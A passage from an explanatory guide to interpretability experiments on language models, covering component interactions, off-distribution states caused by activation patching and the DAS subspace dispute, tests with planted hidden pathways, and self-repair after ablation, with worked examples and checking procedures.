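| Large | Near zero | It works only with other components | Denoise it together with those it may depend on |
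| Near zero | Near zero | It is irrelevant, or its effects cancel | Change the corruption or measure an intermediate outcome |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used the first three patterns to sort the connections between components in GPT-2 small. They then removed one or two connections leading into the same component. Removing one "both needed" connection did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one "either is enough" connection did very little damage, and these connections came almost exclusively from components with the same function. The sorting works only if the noising and denoising searches keep about the same number of connections. Otherwise it misclassifies some connections whose effects simply add up.

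The sign of an interaction is only a clue to the arrangement. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive interactions, although the first group helps the answer and the second harms it. To find out which components depend on each other, the experimenter has to patch them together and calculate

cross-interaction = effect of patching both - effect of patching A - effect of patching B

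With noising, the cross-interaction is 1 - 0 - 0 = +1 in the first toy network and 1 - 1 - 1 = -1 in the second. These signs are the reverse of those for INT, because INT is a component's effect with its partner working minus its effect with the partner missing, and the cross-interaction subtracts them in the opposite order.

When GPT-2 small completed a range of years, ablating one early feed-forward layer lowered the outcome by 0.374, and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so each layer partly compensates when the other is ablated. The S-inhibition head L8H6 and the induction head L5H5 have a cross-interaction of -0.503, as expected if one relies on the other's output and removing either disrupts the same pathway.

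GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible pairs of heads and 487,344 possible groups of three, so an experimenter usually has to start with heads they suspect depend on one another. Ablating heads one at a time won't always identify them. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a component which acts only after another fails can look identical to an irrelevant one in every test that ablates a single component of the intact network.

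*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns which groups of heads are worth testing. It scores large groups as a whole, then gradually moves to smaller ones. On the slowest task with Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes, while noising every head separately took 97. On smaller models it was slower than separate noising. Removing the circuits it found damaged the task about as much as removing circuits built from single-head noising scores (0.65 and 0.64, on a scale where 1 is best). Choosing settings separately for each task raised the method's score to 0.67. So far its main advantage is speed on large models, and a joint patch of a few well-chosen partners is still the most direct test of whether they depend on one another.

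## Checking whether a patch puts the network in a state it never reaches by itself

When an experimenter patches one head with its output from another prompt, the rest of the network is still processing the original prompt. Later layers may therefore receive a combination of values that no ordinary input produces, called an *off-distribution state*. The patched run shows exactly what the network computes in that state, but the network may normally reach the same answer in another way. Exact reruns can't reveal this problem because they reproduce the same unusual state.

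### Two ordinary activations can combine into an unusual one

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a circle. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and every ordinary input gives a point within a distance r of the centre. One prompt gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Copying the first number from the first prompt into the run on the second gives (r, r), and its distance from the centre is

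√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

Each number is within its usual range, but the point is 41% farther out than any ordinary activation can be.

The team proves that the same can happen in any convex region (one without dents or holes), unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In a box, the value of one number doesn't limit the others. The proof doesn't show how often patches leave the region. For example, if the two prompts gave (0.5r, 0) and (0, 0.5r), the combined point would be only 0.71r from the centre.

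Copying a whole activation instead of part of it avoids the problem at the patched location, since the vector comes from a real run. The mismatch can still appear later, when the network combines that vector with activations from the other prompt.

To see how common the problem is, Grant and colleagues tested three methods. The first adds the difference between two average activations, and the second replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. They tested both on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The third, tested on another language model, patches a subspace (a set of directions) found by training. The team compared altered and ordinary activations using the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance the points in one set would have to move to match the other set. For all three methods, this distance was larger than that between two sets of ordinary activations.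 The team points out that this doesn't make the methods or their published results wrong, because some departures from the usual range have no consequences.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of two numbers in an activation. Adding 3 to one and subtracting 3 from the other could move the activation far outside its usual range, but the sum would stay the same. The directions that have no effect on a layer's output make up its *null space*. Grant and colleagues call moving outside the usual range in these directions *harmless divergence*. Changing a number from 2 to 9 is also harmless if later layers use only its sign.

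*Pernicious divergence* activates a pathway that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. The team's example has three units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative. The network classifies an input as A if the outputs add up to more than zero, and as B otherwise. To change a classification from B to A, an experimenter adds the average A activation minus the average B activation.

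| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, with the difference added | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, with the difference added | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention changes both B inputs to A, so it seems to work perfectly. But in the first case, the entire score comes from unit 3, which is inactive on all four ordinary inputs.

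Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest point between the two real A activations. Unit 3 then falls silent and the score returns to zero. But the correction also reduces the second B input's score to zero, although unit 3 was never active there. In both cases, the nearest point is the midpoint of the two A activations, which the network doesn't classify as A. An average of real activations can therefore be an unusual state too, and losing an effect after such a correction doesn't prove that the effect depended on a silent unit.

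The consequences may also appear only in other contexts. When the team added a third class, C, to this network, the activity in unit 3 made C easier to trigger. After the intervention, an extra input of just over 0.75 was enough, whereas an ordinary run would have needed at least 1. An experimenter who tested only contexts with a smaller extra input would have missed this.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. If a company only wants to know whether an intervention makes a model refuse a request, it may be acceptable for the intervention to work through an unusual pathway, but the result is not acceptable evidence of how the model refuses requests by itself.

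### Searching for a direction by training

The risk is greater when a program searches for the intervention that works best. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) does this for patches along a single direction v.

The experimenter starts with a hypothesis about a variable, for example that GPT-2 small keeps track of whether the indirect object came first or second in the opening clause. The hypothesis predicts how the answer should change if only that variable changed. The program patches along v for many pairs of prompts, compares the outputs with the predicted answers and adjusts v to bring them closer, while the network's weights stay fixed. The experimenter then tests v on new pairs and reports the *interchange intervention accuracy*, which is how often the patched network gives the predicted answer.

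Some variables need more than one direction. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version called Boundless DAS, which also learns how many to use.

DAS selects a direction based only on the output that patching it produces, so it can select one that gives the right answer through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a tiny network. The network turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output always equals x. The first number, called *disconnected*, has no effect on the output. The second, called *dormant*, is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. The third carries x to the output.

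Suppose x is 1 and the experimenter patches in values from a run where x was 5. Patching the third number changes the output to 5, while patching the first or the second alone leaves it at 1. But patching along an equal mixture of the first two, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), also changes the output to 5. The two activations, (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), are 4/√2 apart along v, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The new activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is twice the second number plus the third, or 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Of the two numbers in the mixture, only the disconnected one differs between the runs, but the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant one.

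The team also looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They applied DAS to the 3,072 neurons of the feed-forward network in layer 8 to find a direction for the position of the names. Earlier work had found that this layer contributed little to the indirect-object task. The neurons produce an output of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions are disconnected. For comparison, they trained another direction in the residual stream after the same layer.

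| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons in the feed-forward layer | -8% | 0% |
| The learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

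A fall of 100% would leave the two names tied. In the feed-forward layer, patching the learned direction had a much larger effect than patching the whole layer, and removing the disconnected part eliminated most of that effect. In the residual stream, removing the corresponding part made little difference. The team also replaced the feed-forward layer's weights with random ones and still found a direction, which had a stronger effect than the original direction.

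In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped develop DAS, object to calling this an illusion. They think such directions reflect how the network represents information, and argue that ordinary activations vary in directions that the next layer doesn't use. A test that removes the disconnected part could therefore reject genuine findings.

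They demonstrate this with the third number in the tiny network, which both teams accept as the right direction. Without its disconnected part, (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But the new vector is shorter, and scaling it back to length 1 gives 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment. Only one direction in this network affects the output, so removing the disconnected part and rescaling turns both candidates into the same vector. The example therefore can't show whether the test works in a larger network.

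Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is stronger. The direction in the feed-forward layer changed only 4.2% of answers, although GPT-2 small gets more than 90% right. Wu and colleagues would call that a failed search, since they had reached about 85% in a study of another model. They add that a percentage fall in the logit difference can look large when the difference was small to begin with. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this criticism, arguing that several components share the task and that three with a similar effect would reliably change the answer.

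Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov's team changed facts that GPT-2 XL recalls, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower is. The team trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may do nothing more general than return the other prompt's answer.

Both teams found nearly the same numbers for the indirect-object task. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and reached 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward layer. The teams disagree mostly about what to call the feed-forward result. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the original answer, so this result doesn't show that the layer normally supplies the position of the names.

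Another explanation is that the layer contains two copies of the information, their effects cancel, and the patch changes only one copy. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely. They expect to find a misleading direction in nearly every feed-forward layer between two components that exchange information, so this explanation would require all those layers to contain copies that cancel.

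### Planting pathways to test the tests

In an ordinary network, nobody knows for certain which successful patches work for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore added hidden pathways to four language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). The two tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" and choosing "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

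Each planted unit measures a later layer's input along one direction and stays at zero unless the value exceeds the highest one found on any test prompt. The models therefore gave the same answers as before on every prompt, but an intervention could push the value past the threshold. Each test used 24 such units, and the authors tried four designs:

- *Silent* pathways consist of new units that directly favour an answer.
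- *Hijacked* pathways add to the activity of one existing neuron.
- *Distributed* pathways spread the added activity over 64 existing neurons.
- *In-range* pathways spread it over 128 neurons and keep each neuron within its usual range, so only the combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen made 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, including some in unmodified models. To find out whether a successful patch had used a planted pathway, they used a matched intervention, comparing the results with the pathways on and off. If the answer changed back when the pathways were off, the patch had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

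### Distance from ordinary activations is a poor warning

An obvious way to catch such patches is to flag activations that are far from ordinary ones. Liu and Chen tried several distance measures. They also developed a test called *Hidden-Pathway Contribution*, which examines what happens after the patch:

1. Record the usual range of every later neuron in ordinary runs that gave the same answer as the patched run.
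2. Repeat the patched run, but hold each later neuron within its range (a step called *clamping*).
3. Divide the loss in logit difference by the typical logit difference in ordinary runs.

Suppose ordinary runs favour their answer by 3 logits. A patched run favours the new answer by 2.4 logits, but with clamping it favours the old answer by 0.3. The loss is 2.7 logits, and dividing it by 3 gives a score of 0.9, so the new answer depended heavily on unusual activity. A harmless divergence in the null space scores zero because it doesn't change later neurons.

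The next table shows how well each method separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. Each figure is the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks.

| Method | Silent, hijacked and distributed | In-range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest ordinary activation | 0.21 to 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
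| Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much activations usually vary in each direction | 0.28 to 0.82 | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' test, which adds the unusual part of the activation to ordinary runs | 0.57 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.59 |
| How unusual the later layers' activity is | 0.57 to 0.94 | 0.35 to 0.91 |
| Clamping later neurons to their usual ranges | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.39 to 0.94 |

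On the "he" or "she" task, distance to the nearest ordinary activation did worse than guessing in every model. Patches that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to ordinary activations than genuine successes were. The paper suggests that a small change was enough to trigger the pathway, while changing the answer in the normal way often required a larger one.

Clamping worked better than measuring how unusual the later activity was, because unusual activity doesn't always affect the answer. But clamping scored high in the middle column partly because the first three designs push single neurons outside their usual ranges, which is what clamping corrects. Liu and Chen describe these cases as a sanity check and an upper bound.

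### When every neuron stays within its usual range

In-range pathways are the harder test. For these pathways, Liu and Chen also tried moving each later layer's activity towards similar ordinary activity before clamping it, so that the test could detect unusual combinations.

| Model | "He" or "she", clamping only | With correction first | "Is" or "are", clamping only | With correction first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
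| GPT-2 small | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The correction helped in all three larger models, but on the "he" or "she" task in Qwen2.5-7B no method was reliably better than guessing. An experimenter who doesn't know what kind of pathway to expect can't tell in advance whether the test will work. The paper describes the in-range case as unsolved.

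### Trained directions often use hidden pathways

Liu and Chen's results also support the concern about DAS. On the "he" or "she" task, they trained DAS on models with silent, hijacked or distributed pathways. In 81% to 100% of its successes, more than half of the logit difference came from a planted pathway. On the "is" or "are" task, that share ranged from almost none in GPT-2 small to between 47% and 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. DAS relied much less on in-range pathways.

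The researchers then excluded the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal, to see whether DAS could still change the answer without them. On the "he" or "she" task in GPT-2 small, it still succeeded on 12 to 26% of examples with the first three designs, and each success depended mainly on a planted pathway. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network normally uses the learned direction.

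These results also depended on the hardware. When the authors reran one GPT-2 small configuration with the same code and random seed on a different GPU, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and one method's score fell by 0.21. They attribute this to differences in training the direction and calculating the main directions of variation. To repeat an intervention exactly, researchers should therefore save the learned direction itself, not just the seed.

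### How often this happens in unmodified models

Planted pathways can show whether a test works, but not how common such pathways are, so Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to unmodified models. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than a typical ordinary logit difference.

At most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions, including whole-activation patches and unrestricted DAS, were suspicious in GPT-2 small and the two Pythia models, and none were in Qwen2.5-7B. Even restricted DAS looked sound in Pythia-6.9B. After the authors excluded the main direction of variation and the direction that DAS had already found, it succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, with no suspicious successes. The genuine signal probably extends beyond a few directions, as Wu and colleagues had argued.

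Restricted DAS in Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the "is" or "are" task, about 30% of successes were suspicious (49 of 154 with one main direction of variation excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded). All of these cases came from patches at the last token that drove normally active neurons outside their usual ranges. Nobody has confirmed that these successes used the wrong mechanism. Later layers may also have reacted to the clamping itself, which would exaggerate the loss.

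The low figures for the other models don't rule out every kind of hidden pathway. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the first three designs but at most 2.6% for in-range designs. The test also covers only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it could miss a pathway that runs through attention.

### Ways to keep activations natural

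Several methods are designed to prevent unusual states rather than detect them. One is resample ablation. Lawrence Chan and colleagues based *causal scrubbing*, a way of testing a proposed explanation, on it. A resampled value is natural by itself, but it may not fit the values around it, as in the circle example.

Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson's *optimal ablation* replaces a component's output with the value that distorts the network least. This should cause less incidental damage than setting the output to zero, but the network may never produce that value by itself.

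Grace Luo and colleagues trained a generative model on a language model's activations, then used it to move steered activations back towards ordinary ones. This can correct activations in which each number is normal but the combination is unusual. But Liu and Chen note that the method checks an activation only at the place where the experimenter changed it, and the pathways they planted often responded to activations that looked ordinary there.

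Experimenters can also train a direction to keep patched activations close to ordinary ones. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to Boundless DAS for moving the patched activation away from the average of ordinary activations that should carry the same information. A small penalty made the activations more natural without lowering accuracy. When the team trained directions on this penalty alone in an artificial task, the earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions transferred better to classes left out of training. The team warns that a smaller distance lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't remove it.

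Liu and Chen's version penalises unusual activity in later layers instead. On the "he" or "she" task in GPT-2 small, it cut the share of DAS successes that depended mainly on a visible planted pathway from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. With restricted DAS, though, at least 92% of the remaining successes still depended on the planted pathways; a penalty can't make the search find the genuine signal if that signal is unavailable.

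### A procedure for checking a patch

1. Take replacement values from real runs where possible, not from zeros or random noise.
2. Use prompts that differ only in the information under study.
3. Compare the size and direction of the change with the differences between ordinary runs.
4. Clamp later neurons to their usual ranges and see whether the effect remains.
5. Test the same claim with other kinds of intervention, new prompts and patches that should have no effect.

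For the third step, the experimenter can measure the distance between activations from many pairs of ordinary prompts, at the same layer and token position. If most pairs are between 8 and 12 apart and the patch moves the activation by 30, a weaker patch would be a better test. Even a direction learned from an unmodified model can move the activation too far if it is applied too strongly. Liu and Chen applied such directions at up to four times their normal strength in the Pythia models with visible planted pathways. On the "he" or "she" task, 39% to 63% of the successes depended mainly on those pathways. Grant and colleagues note that some published experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

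Neither a normal size nor a normal distance from ordinary activations is enough to show that a patch leaves the network in a state it reaches by itself. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes software for studying reward models, which score other models' answers during training. When a patch's result is far from ordinary activations, the software labels the patch harmless if it has little effect and pernicious if it has a large one. This is a convenient way to choose patches for closer inspection. But a genuine patch should also have a large effect, and Mahalanobis distance, which the software uses, gave inconsistent results in Liu and Chen's tests.

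As a control for the fourth step, the experimenter should also clamp an ordinary run that gives the same answer as the patched run. If clamping changes that run's answer much, the ranges are too narrow or come from too few prompts, and a loss in the patched run is weak evidence that the patch put the network in a state it never reaches by itself.

For the last step, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, path patching, new families of prompts and patches of unrelated states. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used several of these methods in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* to study how models rate their confidence in an answer. They found that in Gemma 3 27B, the line break right after the answer carries information that the model later uses for its rating. Steering, patching and ablating the activation there all affected the rating.

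The team checked that these interventions changed activations by no more than activations differ between ordinary questions. At the next token, the same interventions changed activations by about as much but had no effect on the rating. This is stronger evidence than the size alone, because it shows that a disturbance of this size doesn't always change the rating.

They also swapped activations between questions. Replacing a high-confidence activation with one from a low-confidence question lowered the rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence caused some disruption but no comparable shift. Every swap introduced an activation from another question, so a general disturbance would not explain why the rating moved towards the confidence of the question that supplied it.

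## Checking whether later layers make up for a removed component

An experimenter can underestimate what a component does even when a patch keeps every activation within its usual range. When a head is ablated, later layers receive a different residual stream and produce different outputs, which may push the answer back towards its original value. *Self-repair* is a change in the outputs of later components that offsets the loss within the same forward pass. The weights stay the same, so the network learns nothing, unlike an animal that recovers from a brain lesion.

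### Direct effect and total effect

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by comparing two numbers. A component's *direct effect* is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the right next token, without passing through any later component. The residual stream is a sum, so an experimenter can calculate this from an ordinary run. The *total effect* of an ablation is the change in the logit when the rest of the network responds freely. Then

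self-repair = change in logit - change in direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit. Ablating it brings its direct effect to about zero, a change of -0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the network made up for 60% of the removed effect.

This is a net figure. Some later heads may need information from the ablated head and do worse without it. If they lose 0.2 while others gain 0.5, the formula gives 0.3. It is also of little use for duplicate-token heads, which act through other heads and have almost no direct effect for later layers to replace.

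### From backup heads to ordinary text

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found self-repair while working out the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. When they ablated the name movers, other heads, which they called *backup name movers*, copied the right name to the output instead. Gong and colleagues later found that ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

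Wang's team suspected that self-repair came from *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network to keep it from relying too much on any of them. McGrath and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion weights that was trained without dropout. On 1,209 prompts about facts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. They named this the *Hydra effect*, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it by less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit, so self-repair doesn't require dropout.

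Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on a million tokens of ordinary text and found self-repair in models of several sizes from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Later layers restored anywhere from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed, and in the latter case ablating a useful head improved the prediction.

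Researchers have since found similar responses in newer models, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, a 2025 paper, reports that self-repair of the name mover L9H9 grew as GPT-2 received more training on the indirect-object task. Measurements of self-repair made before such training may therefore not hold afterward.

### Heads and neurons that respond to the loss

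A later component can make up for a removed one by supporting the answer more or by opposing it less. The negative name movers, two heads that attend to the name the network is about to predict and lower its logit, do the latter. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes an experiment that replaced the part of their input that comes from the name movers with values from a prompt about unrelated people. The two heads then paid almost equal attention to the right and wrong names, so they no longer singled out the right one for suppression.

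Single neurons can do the same. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by 0.3 and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7, although no other component has replaced the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda looked for such neurons among the 11,008 in Llama-7B's last feed-forward layer. In over 40% of the cases they examined, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But the neurons differed between prompts. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

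Compensation can also happen inside an attention head. The weights a head gives to earlier tokens add up to 1, so removing one token's score raises the weights of the others. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports that every input tested had cases where removing two large scores together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

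In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how much each source contributed to the repair. They ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the right name. Later parts of the network restored 0.97 of the lost logit difference. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression, 0.51 from the net response of all other heads and feed-forward layers, and 0.14 from normalisation.

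Heads labeled "backup" do not all behave the same way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the noising score of head L10H2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after they ablated the name movers. Head L11H2 went from harming the answer to helping it. But three others, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, mattered about as much as before, even though Wang's team had listed them among the backups most like name movers. The two teams used different ablations and measures, which may explain part of the disagreement.

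### Rescaling by the normalisation layer

Some repair requires no response from any head or neuron. Just before calculating the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Let r be the final stream and u the direction that raises the right token's logit, so that

logit = (r · u) / S

Now ablate a head in the last layer of a Pythia model, where no other component reads its output. The stream changes from r to r + h, where h is the change in the head's output, and S changes to S'. The new logit is

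(r · u + h · u) / S'

Here r · u equals S times the old logit, and h · u equals S times the change in direct effect. Substituting these and subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

change in logit = (S/S' - 1) × old logit + (S/S') × change in direct effect

Suppose the old logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S' is 1.02 because the ablation shortens the residual stream vector by about 2%. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 - 1.02 × 0.5 = -0.31 instead of -0.5, so normalisation makes up for 0.19 of the loss. The same formula applies to a logit difference. If that difference was 3.5 and the head contributed 0.5 to it, normalisation makes up for only 0.06.

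A head with a large direct effect usually writes in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda checked the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Zero ablation shortened the stream on all of them, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. With another head in the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even where the head's direct effect on that logit was positive. For one head in GPT-2 small, though, all three kinds of ablation changed the scale by similar amounts.

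Rushing and Nanda suggest that normalisation may explain about 30% of self-repair, but this figure is very rough. They calculated repair by normalisation as a share of the head's direct effect, not of all repair. They used only the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects, and counted shares below 0 as 0 and shares above 100% as 100%. They acknowledge that the result could partly mean that normalisation outweighs the direct effect on 30% of those tokens.

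Later tests found a smaller role for normalisation. When Gong's team held the normalisation factors fixed, the backup name movers kept about 80% of their growth in importance. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute to normalisation at most 4.5% of the responses they checked in four newer models. But they swapped in values from an opposite prompt, which doesn't necessarily shorten the stream, so their figure doesn't contradict the earlier one.

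### How much signal an ablation removes

Ahmad and colleagues argue that later components don't wait for a failure and then switch on. They gave models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families pairs of true and false statements that differed only in the stated fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The team changed these neurons in steps, on a scale where 1 is the neuron's original value, -1 is its value on the opposite statement and 0 is halfway between:

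dose = 2(m - v) / (b - a)

Here a is the original value, b the value on the opposite statement, m their midpoint and v the replacement.

They then measured 81 later neurons and other directions associated with words for truth and falsity. Of these, 68 responded approximately linearly between doses of 1 and -1, and 52 of the 68 opposed the signal from the main neurons. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at other doses with a typical error of 9% of the response's range. If a component responded only after a failure, its response would have stayed flat and then risen.

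This is good evidence that much of the apparent repair is a weakening of opposition that already existed in the intact network. The test covered one task and deliberately chosen directions, but seven of the ten heads tested in the indirect-object circuit also followed the pattern. The backup name movers were also already partly active, contributing 0.57 before any ablation.

The formula also shows why two ablations of the same neuron can be hard to compare. In this invented example, the neuron's average over all prompts is 5.

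| Value on the original statement | Value on the opposite statement | Dose from zero ablation | Dose from mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | -2 | 0.5 |
| 4.5 | 3.5 | -8 | 2 |

Zero ablation goes past the opposite statement's value in both rows, and much further in the second. Mean ablation weakens the signal in the first row but strengthens it in the second. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which prompt supplies the value. Copying the value from the opposite statement always gives a dose of -1, so the results are easier to compare.

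### Why self-repair happens

Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for continuing to work after an ablation, because nobody ablates its parts while it learns. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training updates might occasionally break a component, which would make backup components useful, but they call this a conjecture.

Rushing and Nanda discuss the *iterative inference hypothesis*, according to which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer revises it to reduce the remaining error. If an early head doesn't copy a name, the draft still lacks it, and a later head with the same ability can copy it instead. In one test, they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, and the backups began copying names. In another, they added a head's output back into its own input, and the head then contributed less. However, they had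 the impression that later layers don't make up for the loss of some basic heads, such as induction heads. Tasks that need several heads to act in sequence also fit the hypothesis poorly.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in intact networks. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's output. The cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers averaged about -0.2, where -1 means exactly opposite directions. The correction also grew or shrank with the previous layer's output, so removing a layer should remove some of the correction too. But this pattern is absent from GPT-2, where Wang's team first found backup heads, so it can't explain every case.

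Rushing and Nanda think some self-repair may be an artefact of ablation, since an ablation can put the network in an off-distribution state. Repair by normalisation is the clearest example. But Gupta and colleagues also saw compensation when they damaged heads without deleting them. They rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, using a deliberately poor method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. Later layers can therefore offset real damage, even if the responses that do so developed for another reason.

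### Freezing later components

An experimenter can test whether a later component is compensating by *freezing* it, which means repeating the ablated run but overwriting that component's output with its value from the intact run. If the component was compensating, the answer gets worse. When Gong's team ablated the name movers and froze the backup heads, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

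Gupta and colleagues did this in six Pythia models on the indirect-object task. They ablated enough heads in each model to remove a direct contribution of roughly 0.8. A negative number in the table means the ablation improved the answer.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference, nothing frozen | Fall with backup heads frozen | Fall with backup and suppressing heads frozen |
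|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | -0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | -0.23 | -0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | -0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The ablated heads in the three smallest models might look useless from the third column alone. The larger models repaired less, partly because they had less suppression to remove. In the intact 410M model, the suppressing heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model.

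Important changes can occur even when the overall response is small. In the 12B model, the direct contributions of the remaining heads, excluding the suppressing ones, rose by only 0.07 in total, but freezing the backup heads made the fall 0.30 larger. Some heads may have helped while others did the opposite, though the team hasn't tested this.

Freezing also has side effects. In the three largest models, freezing both groups made the logit difference fall by more than the ablated heads had directly contributed. A frozen head passes on a value from a different run, and later components respond to that value, so the result includes more than the effect of the ablation without its repair.

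### A procedure for testing a component

1. Calculate the component's direct effect in an intact run.
2. Ablate it, preferably with values from matched prompts, and compare the total effect with the direct effect.
3. Repeat the ablation with all later components and the normalisation factor frozen.
4. Unfreeze them in stages.
5. Ablate the component together with its suspected backups.

In the third step, everything later is frozen, so the logit must change by the same amount as the direct effect, apart from rounding. Any other result points to a mistake in the code.

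Here is how the fourth step could look for the head with a direct effect of 0.5, using invented logits:

| Run | Logit of the right token |
|---|---|
| Intact | 10.0 |
| Head ablated, everything later frozen | 9.5 |
| Head ablated, only normalisation free | 9.6 |
| Head ablated, everything free | 9.8 |

Normalisation restored 0.1 and later components restored 0.2. Because of interactions, unfreezing them in another order could divide the 0.3 differently.

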